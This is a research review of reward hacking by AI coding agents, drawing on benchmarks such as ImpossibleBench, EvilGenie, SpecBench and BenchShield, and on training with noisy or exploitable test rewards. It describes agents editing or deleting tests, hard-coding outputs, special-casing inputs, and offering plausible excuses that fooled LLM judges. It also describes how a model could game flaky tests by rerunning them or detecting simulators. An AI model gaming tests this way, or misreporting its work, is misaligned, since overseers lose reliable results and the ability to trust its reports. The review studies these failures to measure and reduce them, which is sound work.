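- Trajectory review: people or language models read the record of the run. They can catch failed attempts, but they may believe a plausible excuse, and the record may not show whether an attempt affected the score.

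### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs a whole project, and 103 short programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each task has two altered versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result. In the payment task, the discount test might require 81 when the specification implies 80. The "conflicting" version keeps the original assertion and adds one that contradicts it, so the test requires both 80 and 81.

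Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if the two disagreed. An agent can pass only by breaking the specification or editing the tests. Zhong and colleagues checked the altered project tests by running them on the official fix and on the unrepaired code. They discarded any alteration that either version passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not check the tests for the short problems this way because they had no official solutions for them.

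This check shows that the official fix fails, but an agent might still read a one-off test as clarifying a vague bug report and satisfy it in good faith. That explanation is less plausible for the conflicting version, because no ordinary program can satisfy both requirements.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off project tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting project tasks, and o3 on 49%. On the one-off short problems, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% (3 of 103). Agents had no tools for the short problems in this set-up, so they could not edit the tests. This explains at most part of the lower rate, because when GPT-5 cheated on the one-off project tasks, it usually special-cased inputs, which it could also have done on the short problems.

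Zhong and colleagues sorted the exploits into four categories: editing the tests, redefining how the program compares values, making results depend on earlier calls, and special-casing the test inputs. On the conflicting project tasks, test edits made up more than 79% of the exploits by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while each category made up more than 14% of those by GPT-5 and o3. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, object that a user would arguably want a wrong test corrected if the instructions hadn't forbidden it. The rates for Claude models therefore partly measure disobedience, not only willingness to fake a result.

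Every pass in this benchmark is supposed to be an exploit, so Zhong and colleagues also used the passes to test whether language models can recognise exploits. Two Claude models used as judges flagged 86–89% of the exploits on short problems but only 42–65% on project tasks. In one case, a judge accepted an agent's claim that it had kept the wrong behaviour for "backward compatibility". Trajectory reviews of large projects may therefore miss many exploits.

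The models in these experiments date from 2025, and the rates show how they behaved when a test contradicted the task. The rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are right.

### Solvable problems and three ways to catch a cheat

Gabor and colleagues studied problems that agents could mostly solve honestly. They gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with ten minutes for each. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest. For 145 of the problems, the tests agreed with the problem statement.

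| Outcome on the 145 problems | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files before testing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a rule that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

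Clear exploits were rare, at about 1% to 2% per agent. The rate for Claude Code depends on whether one counts its partial rules, such as always answering 0 for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues call these rules misaligned but not reward hacking, because they might be an agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve.

The researchers also compared three detection methods. Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were exploits, three used partial rules, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more partial rules, all from Claude Code, passed both the visible and held-out tests. Two of the agent's three hard-coded programs on the 145 problems failed the visible tests, so a researcher who examined only passing runs would have missed them.

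File-edit detection found one edit and five deletions, all by Gemini CLI, and all six submitted programs were correct. It found none of the hard-coded answers. A GPT-5 judge did much better on the 145 problems, with one false alarm and no known misses. But apart from spot checks, people reviewed only submissions that some automatic method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would count as honest. Contest programs are also short, which probably makes them easier to judge than the project tasks in *ImpossibleBench*.

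### High visible scores and low hidden ones

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to write complete programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test asks for both in one query. The measure is

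$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length was a weak predictor for individual runs, though, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

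Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap" and argue that a positive value reflects gaming, because the specification already requires the combined features. But an agent can also produce a positive value by honestly trying to make features work together and failing. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that agents had more often built the features in isolation. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which is what we would expect if the cause were mainly a lack of skill.

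In one case, Codex was asked for a C compiler and produced a program that returned stored outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software around the agent discarded it because the fake one scored higher on the visible tests. So an agent may do mostly honest work and still deliver an exploit if other software automatically keeps its best-scoring version.

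More search steps didn't close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed the visible score. A program that passes 20% of the visible tests can have a gap of at most 20 points. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible suite cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database but raised it by 25 points for the C compiler.

Like *SpecBench*, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026) provides evidence that the gap can widen over a long run. It covers thousands of trajectories in which agents repeatedly optimised code against public tasks while the researchers kept other tasks hidden. On KernelBench, which involves code for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimisations improved the public result but not the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share of such cases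 rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

Regressional Goodhart could produce that increase even if agents don't cheat more as they go on, because a hundred steps offer more chances than ten to keep a version that does well on the public tasks by luck. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench settings but did not consistently help on ALE-Bench.

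*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found a decline in a similar measure. AI agents repeatedly rewrote their own harness to improve themselves, and an algorithm selected versions by a numerical score. The researchers then measured reward hacking on 38 combinations of GPU code and context that were not used in the selection. Later agents hacked less than earlier ones, although the study doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible. Selecting on a score can evidently also reduce exploitation, at least when the harness is changing rather than a single program under test.

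### Whether exploits come after honest work

If failure drives agents to cheat, exploits should follow failed honest attempts. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 trajectories, found reward hacking in 314 (69%), and recorded when the exploits began.

The 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. Most of the trajectories (383) came from public checks by the maintainers of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 3. The researchers selected the other 73 from 31,482 runs on two further benchmarks, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. They required complete records and included both naturally occurring and deliberately elicited exploits. Of these 73 runs, 62 contained reward hacking, but the study does not label the other 31,409.

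The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents do legitimate work before they exploit anything. The timing fits the idea that failure comes first, but only weakly. If each agent made one attempt at a random moment, the median would be 50%, which isn't much earlier. Attempts could also come late because an agent needs time to learn how its environment works and to produce something it can submit. The researchers recorded which weakness in the environment made each exploit possible, but their timing results don't show whether a failed test prompted it.

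The study also shows that trajectories can be hard to judge. A language model given only the task, the trajectory and the outcome labelled 40 runs with about 36% accuracy, worse than guessing. Missing information alone would push its accuracy towards 50%, so the model probably also used different criteria from the human reviewers. Zheng and colleagues built a system that also records what the grader received and where the reward came from. It gave no verdict in 18 of 144 cases and was right in 96% of the rest.

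### Ordinary benchmarks and newer models

Agents also exploit benchmarks that nobody designed to tempt them. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. A language model reviewed 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out.

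Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models exploit benchmarks far more, but notes that GPT models didn't show the same increase.

These figures also suggest that Opus 4.8 often looked up answers it didn't need. If it retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, those successes make up about 55% of all tasks, yet blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the known fix. This estimate is rough because results vary between runs and blocking internet access could also hinder honest work. But inability to solve the task can't be the main reason for most of the lookups.

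METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure.

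| How METR treats cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement, according to a quote in R&D World. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and Cursor's results suggest this is often wrong. Counting it as a success assumes the model could have, which nobody has shown either. Leaving out the cheating runs avoids both assumptions but discards data from several of the longest tasks, which makes the interval very wide.

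Some recent results are lower. Cole and colleagues found exploit attempts in 1.3% of trials in the OWE-Bench audit described earlier, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of SWE-Marathon in which agents bypassed the grader in 10.2% of runs. The results vary too widely for a single rate to describe current agents. The rate depends on the model, what the agent can reach and what the researchers count.

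### Does failure cause exploitation?

Failure and exploitation could occur together without one causing the other. Hard tasks might lead to both more failed tests and more exploitation because agents can't solve them. To find out whether failure itself increases exploitation, researchers need to vary the amount of failure while keeping the tasks the same.

*ImpossibleBench* compared agents allowed one submission with agents allowed several, with feedback after each rejection. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting project tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. The tasks were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the increase in cheating.

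However, an extra submission gives the agent another chance to cheat as well as another failure, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Agents could also run commands before submitting, so even those with one submission may have seen tests fail many times. The five points therefore measure the combined effect of extra rejections and extra chances to cheat, not the full effect of failure.

The share of runs that include cheating rises only from 33% to 38% when agents are allowed up to ten submissions. If an agent had an independent 33% chance of cheating on each submission, the share would reach 98% by the tenth. Models and tasks differ, so the actual figure should be lower than that, but such a small rise suggests that whether an agent cheats depends mostly on the model, the task and what the agent has seen before any submission is rejected.

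The value of extra submissions to a developer depends on how many tasks have wrong tests. Suppose a share $w$ of tasks are like the conflicting ones and the rest are like the originals. Allowing several submissions adds $3(1-w)$ percentage points of passes and $5w$ percentage points of cheating. If a cheat does as much harm as a correct pass does good, the extra submissions are worthwhile while $w$ is below 37.5%. If a cheat does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to about 6%. Both limits are too high if some of the extra passes on the original tasks were also exploits.

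Zhong and colleagues also found that the easier the original task was, the more often agents cheated on its impossible version, which counts against the difficulty explanation. They suggest that an agent needs time to understand a difficult project even to cheat on it. The 50-turn limit would make this matter more. The pattern also fits the geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues, in which the danger is greatest once honest improvements run out. On an easy task, an agent soon fixes everything it can and has only the contradictory test left.

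On solvable problems, too, agents usually submitted honest but incorrect programs when the problem was too hard for them. Across the three agents in *EvilGenie*, 136 of 435 runs on these problems ended this way, while only 4 ended in hard-coded answers.

Agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 runs on the nine problems with faulty tests, compared with 4 of 435 runs on the problems with sound tests. Some of the faulty tests accepted only one of several correct answers, and others contradicted the problem statement. The difference is large, though nine problems are a small sample.

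On the nine faulty problems, GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 44% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 33%. Gabor and colleagues compare this with the impossible short problems, where the same two models, running as agents with tools, cheated at rates of around 0% and 5%. The researchers suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but different from their own than one that is wrong. The agents in *ImpossibleBench* were also explicitly told not to change their code to fit a faulty test, which could account for some of the difference.

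Pressure to continue may also increase hacking, apart from any effect of repeated failure. Jain reports that hacking attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, but gives no figures. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 4 to 5 points lower in the restricted environment at its three lower effort settings and 8 to 9 points lower at the two highest. Greater effort probably means longer runs with more opportunities to look things up, so this doesn't show that failure caused the larger drop.

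The evidence suggests that repeated failure increases exploitation somewhat, but that difficulty alone explains little of it. A failure that honest work can't fix seems more dangerous. The payment agent faces one if its code is correct but the bank simulator keeps timing out. A flaky timeout test is less dangerous than a permanently faulty one because it may pass on the next run without any exploit. But if the machine stays busy all afternoon, the agent faces the same situation as in the faulty contest problems, with correct code and a test that keeps failing.

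## What training on unreliable tests teaches

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them for passing tests, and this training affects how readily an agent exploits a test. Random errors in the tests usually slow the model's learning, but it still learns to write correct code. If the tests accept the same defective work every time, the model can learn to produce it.

### How training from test results works

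In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same task.
2. The tests score each solution, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's "advantage".
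4. The software adjusts the model's weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight versions of the discount fix, and only the two correct ones pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passing versions have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all eight had passed or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that round.

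Suppose a busy machine makes the timeout test fail on one of the two correct versions. That version's advantage drops from 1.73 to −0.38, so this update makes a correct solution less likely. But similar code will usually pass in later rounds. Over thousands of rounds, correct code still gets a higher average reward than defective code, and the errors tend to average out.

By contrast, more training can't average out the error from a weak test. The function that always takes off 20 per cent passes the discount test in every round, so it gets the same reward as the correct one.

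*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct, and systematic if it also depends on what the solution contains. Real flaky tests can fall in between. For example, if correct payment code times out more often when it is slower, the model can learn to write faster code, which does no harm.

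### When noisy rewards still teach

Rad and colleagues derive a condition for learning from random errors. It depends on a single number:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-failure rate} - \text{false-pass rate}.$$

If the tests reject 20% of correct solutions and accept 30% of defective ones, a correct solution earns an average reward of 0.8 and a defective one 0.3. The difference, $J$, is 0.5. Training favours correct solutions when $J$ is positive and defective ones when it is negative. When $J$ is zero, training has no consistent direction.

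In their simplified model of GRPO, the share $p$ of defective solutions to a task changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With the error rates above, learning runs at half its normal speed when half of the solutions are defective, at about a third when 10% are, and at about an eighth when 1% are. The slowdown grows because false failures keep the rewards noisy even when almost every solution is correct.

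Flaky failures unrelated to the code can't make $J$ negative by themselves. In the earlier example of 1,000 slightly flaky tests, only 37% of suite runs pass on correct code. If the suite misses 30% of defective programs, those programs also pass only 37% of the time, so $J$ falls from 0.7 to $0.37 \times 0.7 \approx 0.26$, which slows training without changing its direction.

Rad and colleagues predict that random noise with a positive $J$ changes the speed of learning but not its final result, which they summarise as "rate, not fate". They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks with artificial noise, and accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. However, the prediction holds in the limit of infinite training, and real training stops sooner. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model in this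 experiment scored 20.8 with clean tests. With $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, so the score depends on more than $J$ even when errors are random.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also found that a gap persisted. It trained two small models on school mathematics with random reward errors and increased computing power by sampling more solutions per problem. The result suggests that extra computing power may not efficiently make up for a noisy check, though it doesn't directly refute a prediction about training for longer.

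Developers who know the error rates can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract the false-pass rate from the reward and divide by $J$. With the rates above, a pass counts as 1.4 and a failure as −0.6, which average to 1 for correct solutions and 0 for defective ones. GRPO's averaging step would cancel this adjustment, so they use the corrected values in place of the usual advantages. The correction assumes that errors don't depend on the content of the solution, so it can't fully correct for a test that always accepts one particular wrong program.

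### How much random noise training tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted test results while training models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained on 374 problems and evaluated the models on 90 others with uncorrupted tests. Most of their repeated runs used Qwen3 8B, but they also trained GLM4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

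They compared four patterns of noise, and redrew the errors each time the model was given a problem. The table shows the average share of tests passed at the end of training, minus small penalties for badly formatted answers, when each pattern had a 10% chance of flipping results.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result for every solution in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
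| One test's results for every solution in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every result for one solution | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The models scored 0.487 and 0.609 before training, so they learned a great deal under every noise pattern. Most of the noisy results come from only one or two runs, but in both models, noise that affected each solution separately reduced the improvement more than noise that affected the whole group.

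The arithmetic of GRPO may explain why. If every result in a group flips, every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the average update is $(1-2p)$ times the noise-free update, so 20% noise leaves 60% of the signal. When results flip separately, they instead scramble the ranking within the group, as when one of two correct discount fixes failed its test because the machine was busy.

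Plesner and colleagues tested higher noise levels mainly with the whole-group pattern. In the current version of their paper, average scores for Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, although some later papers cite a tolerance of 15%. Scores stayed within about 2 points at 30% noise and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the 1- and 2-point differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

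These figures probably understate the harm of flaky tests. A timeout test that fails at random on individual solutions is closest to the separate flips, which lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 3 points at only 10% noise. However, the experiment also turned failures into passes, while a busy machine only turns passes into failures. If the machine is busy while the tests score a whole group, the timeout test fails for every solution, so it can't distinguish between them in that round, but it doesn't score worse solutions above better ones.

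### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly by training two models on sums with several decimal numbers, where the correct answer is always known. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false failures also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid them. For example, when the check rejected every answer written in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese.

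Systematic false passes did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The results differed because the two words usually came with different kinds of answers. Answers with "Certainly" tended to contain ordinary working, which was mostly right. In answers with "Python", the model tended to write some code and then make up its output, so rewarding the word also rewarded that habit. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with a range of three-word phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and went with wrong answers led to collapse, while those that went with right answers led to a plateau.

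A low error rate at the start therefore did not guarantee safety. One check accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. When the researchers halved that range by accepting wrong answers on only one side, the initial false-pass rate fell but the final results were worse. The model had probably learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) demonstrates the same danger without training a language model. Simple search programs chose answer templates based on the reward they earned from deliberately buggy checks. On arithmetic tasks, one program reached an average reward of 0.967, though only 15% of its answers passed a stricter check. The templates already included answers that exploited the bugs, so the experiment shows how rewards amplify an available exploit but doesn't measure how easily a model would invent one.

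### Training on a leaky test suite

Researchers planted the errors in these experiments. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) instead studied weaknesses that already existed in the MBPP tests. Zhang trained two copies of the same model on the same 250 tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and one with a stricter set from another project (about 105 per task), and kept everything else the same. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, training for 400 steps each time, and registered the main analysis in advance.

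The original tests added 8.37 percentage points to the training reward by accepting programs that the stricter tests rejected. On new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 1.5 points as negligible. The new tasks were also scored with the stricter kind of tests, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained on them.

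Zhang then audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stricter tests rejected. The audit confirmed that about 48% were wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed only because of quirks in the stricter tests, so those tests removed some false passes but added false failures. The added failures could have hidden some of the benefit of removing false passes.

The models don't appear to have learned to exploit the weak tests. False passes were already at their long-run rate in the first training steps and did not increase, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. Untrained versions of the models wrote the same wrong programs. Sixteen solutions per task, sampled before training, predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

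Persistent false passes ruined the arithmetic models but did little harm here, probably because each weak test accepted a different mistake. In the largest category of false passes that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were distinct. Learning to take off 20 per cent in the discount task wouldn't help the model pass a task about sorting names, whereas writing "python" worked on every sum. When an exploit works on many tasks, as overwriting the test file does, training reinforces the same habit on each of them.

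The experiments used short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two other model families gave similar results on the main measurements, but larger models, longer training or tasks that let an agent edit files could change the outcome.

### Does the distinction hold?

Gupta and Joshi's review broadly supports the distinction between random errors and persistent false passes, but they add that persistence alone isn't enough. The most important factor is whether the model can trigger the error often enough for training to reinforce it. In one experiment they cite, a model that could overwrite the program evaluating its code ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Zhang's leaky tests also had persistent errors, but the model found no general way to exploit them.

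Random noise isn't always harmless either. The review cites a case in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when developers fix the length of training or penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

The review uses categories from Egashira and colleagues, so its agreement with them is not fully independent. Of its 46 training studies, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also report that there are no training studies yet of checks on agents' work. The distinction is well supported for models that write a single answer, but it is still a prediction for agents that run tests and edit files.

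### Some models don't find the exploit

Training can only reinforce an exploit that the model sometimes produces. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the AI research group EleutherAI describes trying to train models to cheat and mostly failing. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems, covering 26 types of exploit, with descriptions that hinted at the weaknesses. They trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning.

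Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked the models to look for exploits. In the training run that EleutherAI shows, the gap between the exploitable check and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that gap came from honest but buggy attempts that passed weak tests.

The researchers next fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

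These null results show that training on a vulnerable test doesn't automatically produce a reward hacker. They are weaker evidence about current frontier models, many of which already exploit tests before any further training, so the reward can reinforce that behavior from the start.

### Does learned exploitation spread?

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes Anthropic's November 2025 report of this effect. Anthropic's models learned to exploit coding tasks from the company's real training and then behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to those tasks.

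Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS. They used programming-contest problems with three planted weaknesses and told the models about these in one of two ways. In one version, they described the exploits in the prompt but told the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, then gave it the problems without mentioning the exploits in the prompt.

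When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models learned about the exploits from documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. In EleutherAI's experiments, by contrast, GPT-OSS learned to cheat more easily than Qwen, so how easily a model family learns to cheat probably depends on how it learns about the exploits.

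Other misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the document version, the overall misalignment score of the Olmo models ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate ranged from 15% to 65% across four training runs. For GPT-OSS 120B with the prompt, the increase was minimal. The researchers generally evaluated each model just after its cheating peaked, so these scores don't describe a typical point in training.

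The documents may explain part of the effect. In two of the four models, training on them raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning began. Anthropic did not see this in its own experiment. One Olmo 7B run had the highest misalignment score in the document version. But models trained without working exploits also drifted somewhat towards misbehaviour, so the effect of cheating is less certain.

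So learned cheating sometimes spreads. Both experiments involved deliberate exploits that the researchers had described to the models, so they don't show that training on flaky tests, or on weak tests that accept honest mistakes, would have the same effect. Zhang notes that honest mistakes lack the element of cheating that may drive the spread, but that study didn't test this.

### Could a flaky test become exploitable?

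An agent can exploit a random error in a test if it controls how often the test runs. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

In the earlier example, correct code passes the timeout test 80% of the time and defective code passes 30% of the time. If half of the agent's programs are correct and the training software runs the test once after submission, the average reward is 0.55. If the software instead accepts any passing run from before submission, an agent that runs the test until it passes, up to five times, averages 0.92 with the same code. GRPO would favour the trajectories with more reruns, so the agent could learn to rerun the test instead of fixing the program.

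That habit would also weaken the reward for correct code. $J$ falls from 0.5 with one run to 0.17 with up to five and 0.03 with up to ten. It never becomes negative in this example, so training wouldn't favour defective code over correct code, but it would almost stop distinguishing between them. Hu and colleagues found that agents already repeat tests in at least half of their tasks, so agents wouldn't have to discover the habit.

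If the training software scores only a fresh run of the submitted code, the agent gets no direct reward for rerunning tests beforehand. But if its changes to the test files are kept, the agent could add an automatic retry to the test, and the training software would then rerun the test whenever it failed.

Even in a fresh run with locked test files, the flaky timeout test gives the model another incentive to cheat. Correct payment code earns 0.8 on average because the test sometimes fails it by mistake. Code that detects the simulated bank and skips the slow steps might pass every time and earn 1. If the test were reliable, both would earn 1 and training would not favor the exploit. Because the random false failures lower only the correct code's reward, they could teach the model to avoid the test's conditions instead of meeting them.

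## Written budgets and enforced limits

People who use a coding agent usually can't change how its developers trained it, but they can limit how much work it does on a task. If a busy machine makes a test fail, an enforced limit of 50 tool calls stops the payment agent from editing correct code all afternoon. Whether a limit also improves the agent's work depends on what the limit counts, whether the agent knows about it, and what the harness does when the agent reaches it.

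### Kinds of limit

A stated budget is a limit written in the agent's instructions, such as "use at most 50 tool calls". A running display shows the agent how much of the budget is left after each step. An enforced budget is a limit at which the harness ends the run, whether or not the agent knew about the limit.

Written budgets and enforced limits can exist separately. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget with a countdown that Claude can see and use to decide what to prioritise, but the budget is only "advisory". Docker's *Budget*, a page of documentation for the company's agent software, describes an enforced limit on money, tokens or working time. The software stops any run that crosses a limit and reports which one it was, but no limit is set by default.

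| What the limit counts | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Follows the cost of the run closely | The agent can't easily count them |
| Tool calls | The agent can count them | Reading a short file counts as much as running a 20-minute test suite |
| Attempts at a fix | Ends a long series of failed repairs | Can stop an agent that learns something from each failure |
| Reruns of a test on unchanged code | Prevents rerunning until green | Any edit, even a useless one, allows new reruns |

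A single overall limit would eventually stop the payment agent, but the agent might use it all rewriting correct code. A separate limit on reruns, such as the four runs derived earlier, would make the agent try something else while it still had tokens left. It could then run the timeout test on the old code, which is more informative than a fifth run on the new code. The harness could enforce this limit by checking whether any file has changed since the test last ran.

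### A placebo-controlled experiment

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated the effect of enforcing a token limit from the effect of telling the agent about it. Their 5,835 runs used two open models, mainly a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder.

The main test used 136 short Python functions, each with a bug. The harness gave the model a function, ran each attempted fix against hidden tests and reported only how many tests had passed. The loop ended when every test passed, the budget ran out or the model had taken ten turns. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

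Nabi and colleagues compared five conditions, running each task four times in each (544 runs). As a placebo, they told the model that the task was part of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations, using a sentence as long as the budget announcement but unrelated to it.

| Condition | Added sentence | Limit enforced | Runs that fixed the bug | Tokens per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
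| Information only | Budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent limit | None | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Silent limit with placebo | Unrelated | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| Announced limit | Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the limit without telling the model lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per fix to about a twelfth. Most of the reduction came from runs that were failing anyway. In the baseline, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. If each of them had used 35,000 tokens by then, those runs would account for 87% of the baseline's tokens.

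The average number of tokens per fix understates how many the last fixes took. The baseline used 9,458 more tokens per run than the silent limit and fixed 20 more bugs per 100 runs, so each additional fix took about 47,000 tokens. Those tokens may still be cheap if the alternative is paying a programmer for an hour.

A limit between 1,532 and 40,000 tokens might keep much of the saving and lose fewer fixes. In a smaller experiment on 18 other tasks, the success rate was 63.0% with a limit of about one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

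Announcing the limit did not improve the success rate, which was 2.8 points lower than with the placebo (interval from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.7). With a tighter limit of about one attempt, the rate was 4.2 points lower, and the interval excluded zero (a loss of 0.2 to 8.1 points). Nabi and colleagues had predicted that announcing the limit would do no harm and might help.

Without the placebo, Nabi and colleagues would probably have reached the opposite conclusion. The announced limit beat the silent one by 4.4 points, with an interval entirely above zero, but the placebo, an unrelated sentence, beat it by 7.2. The simplest explanation is that adding almost any sentence to this prompt changed what the model wrote. But they tried only one unrelated sentence, and its mention of an evaluation may have had its own effect.

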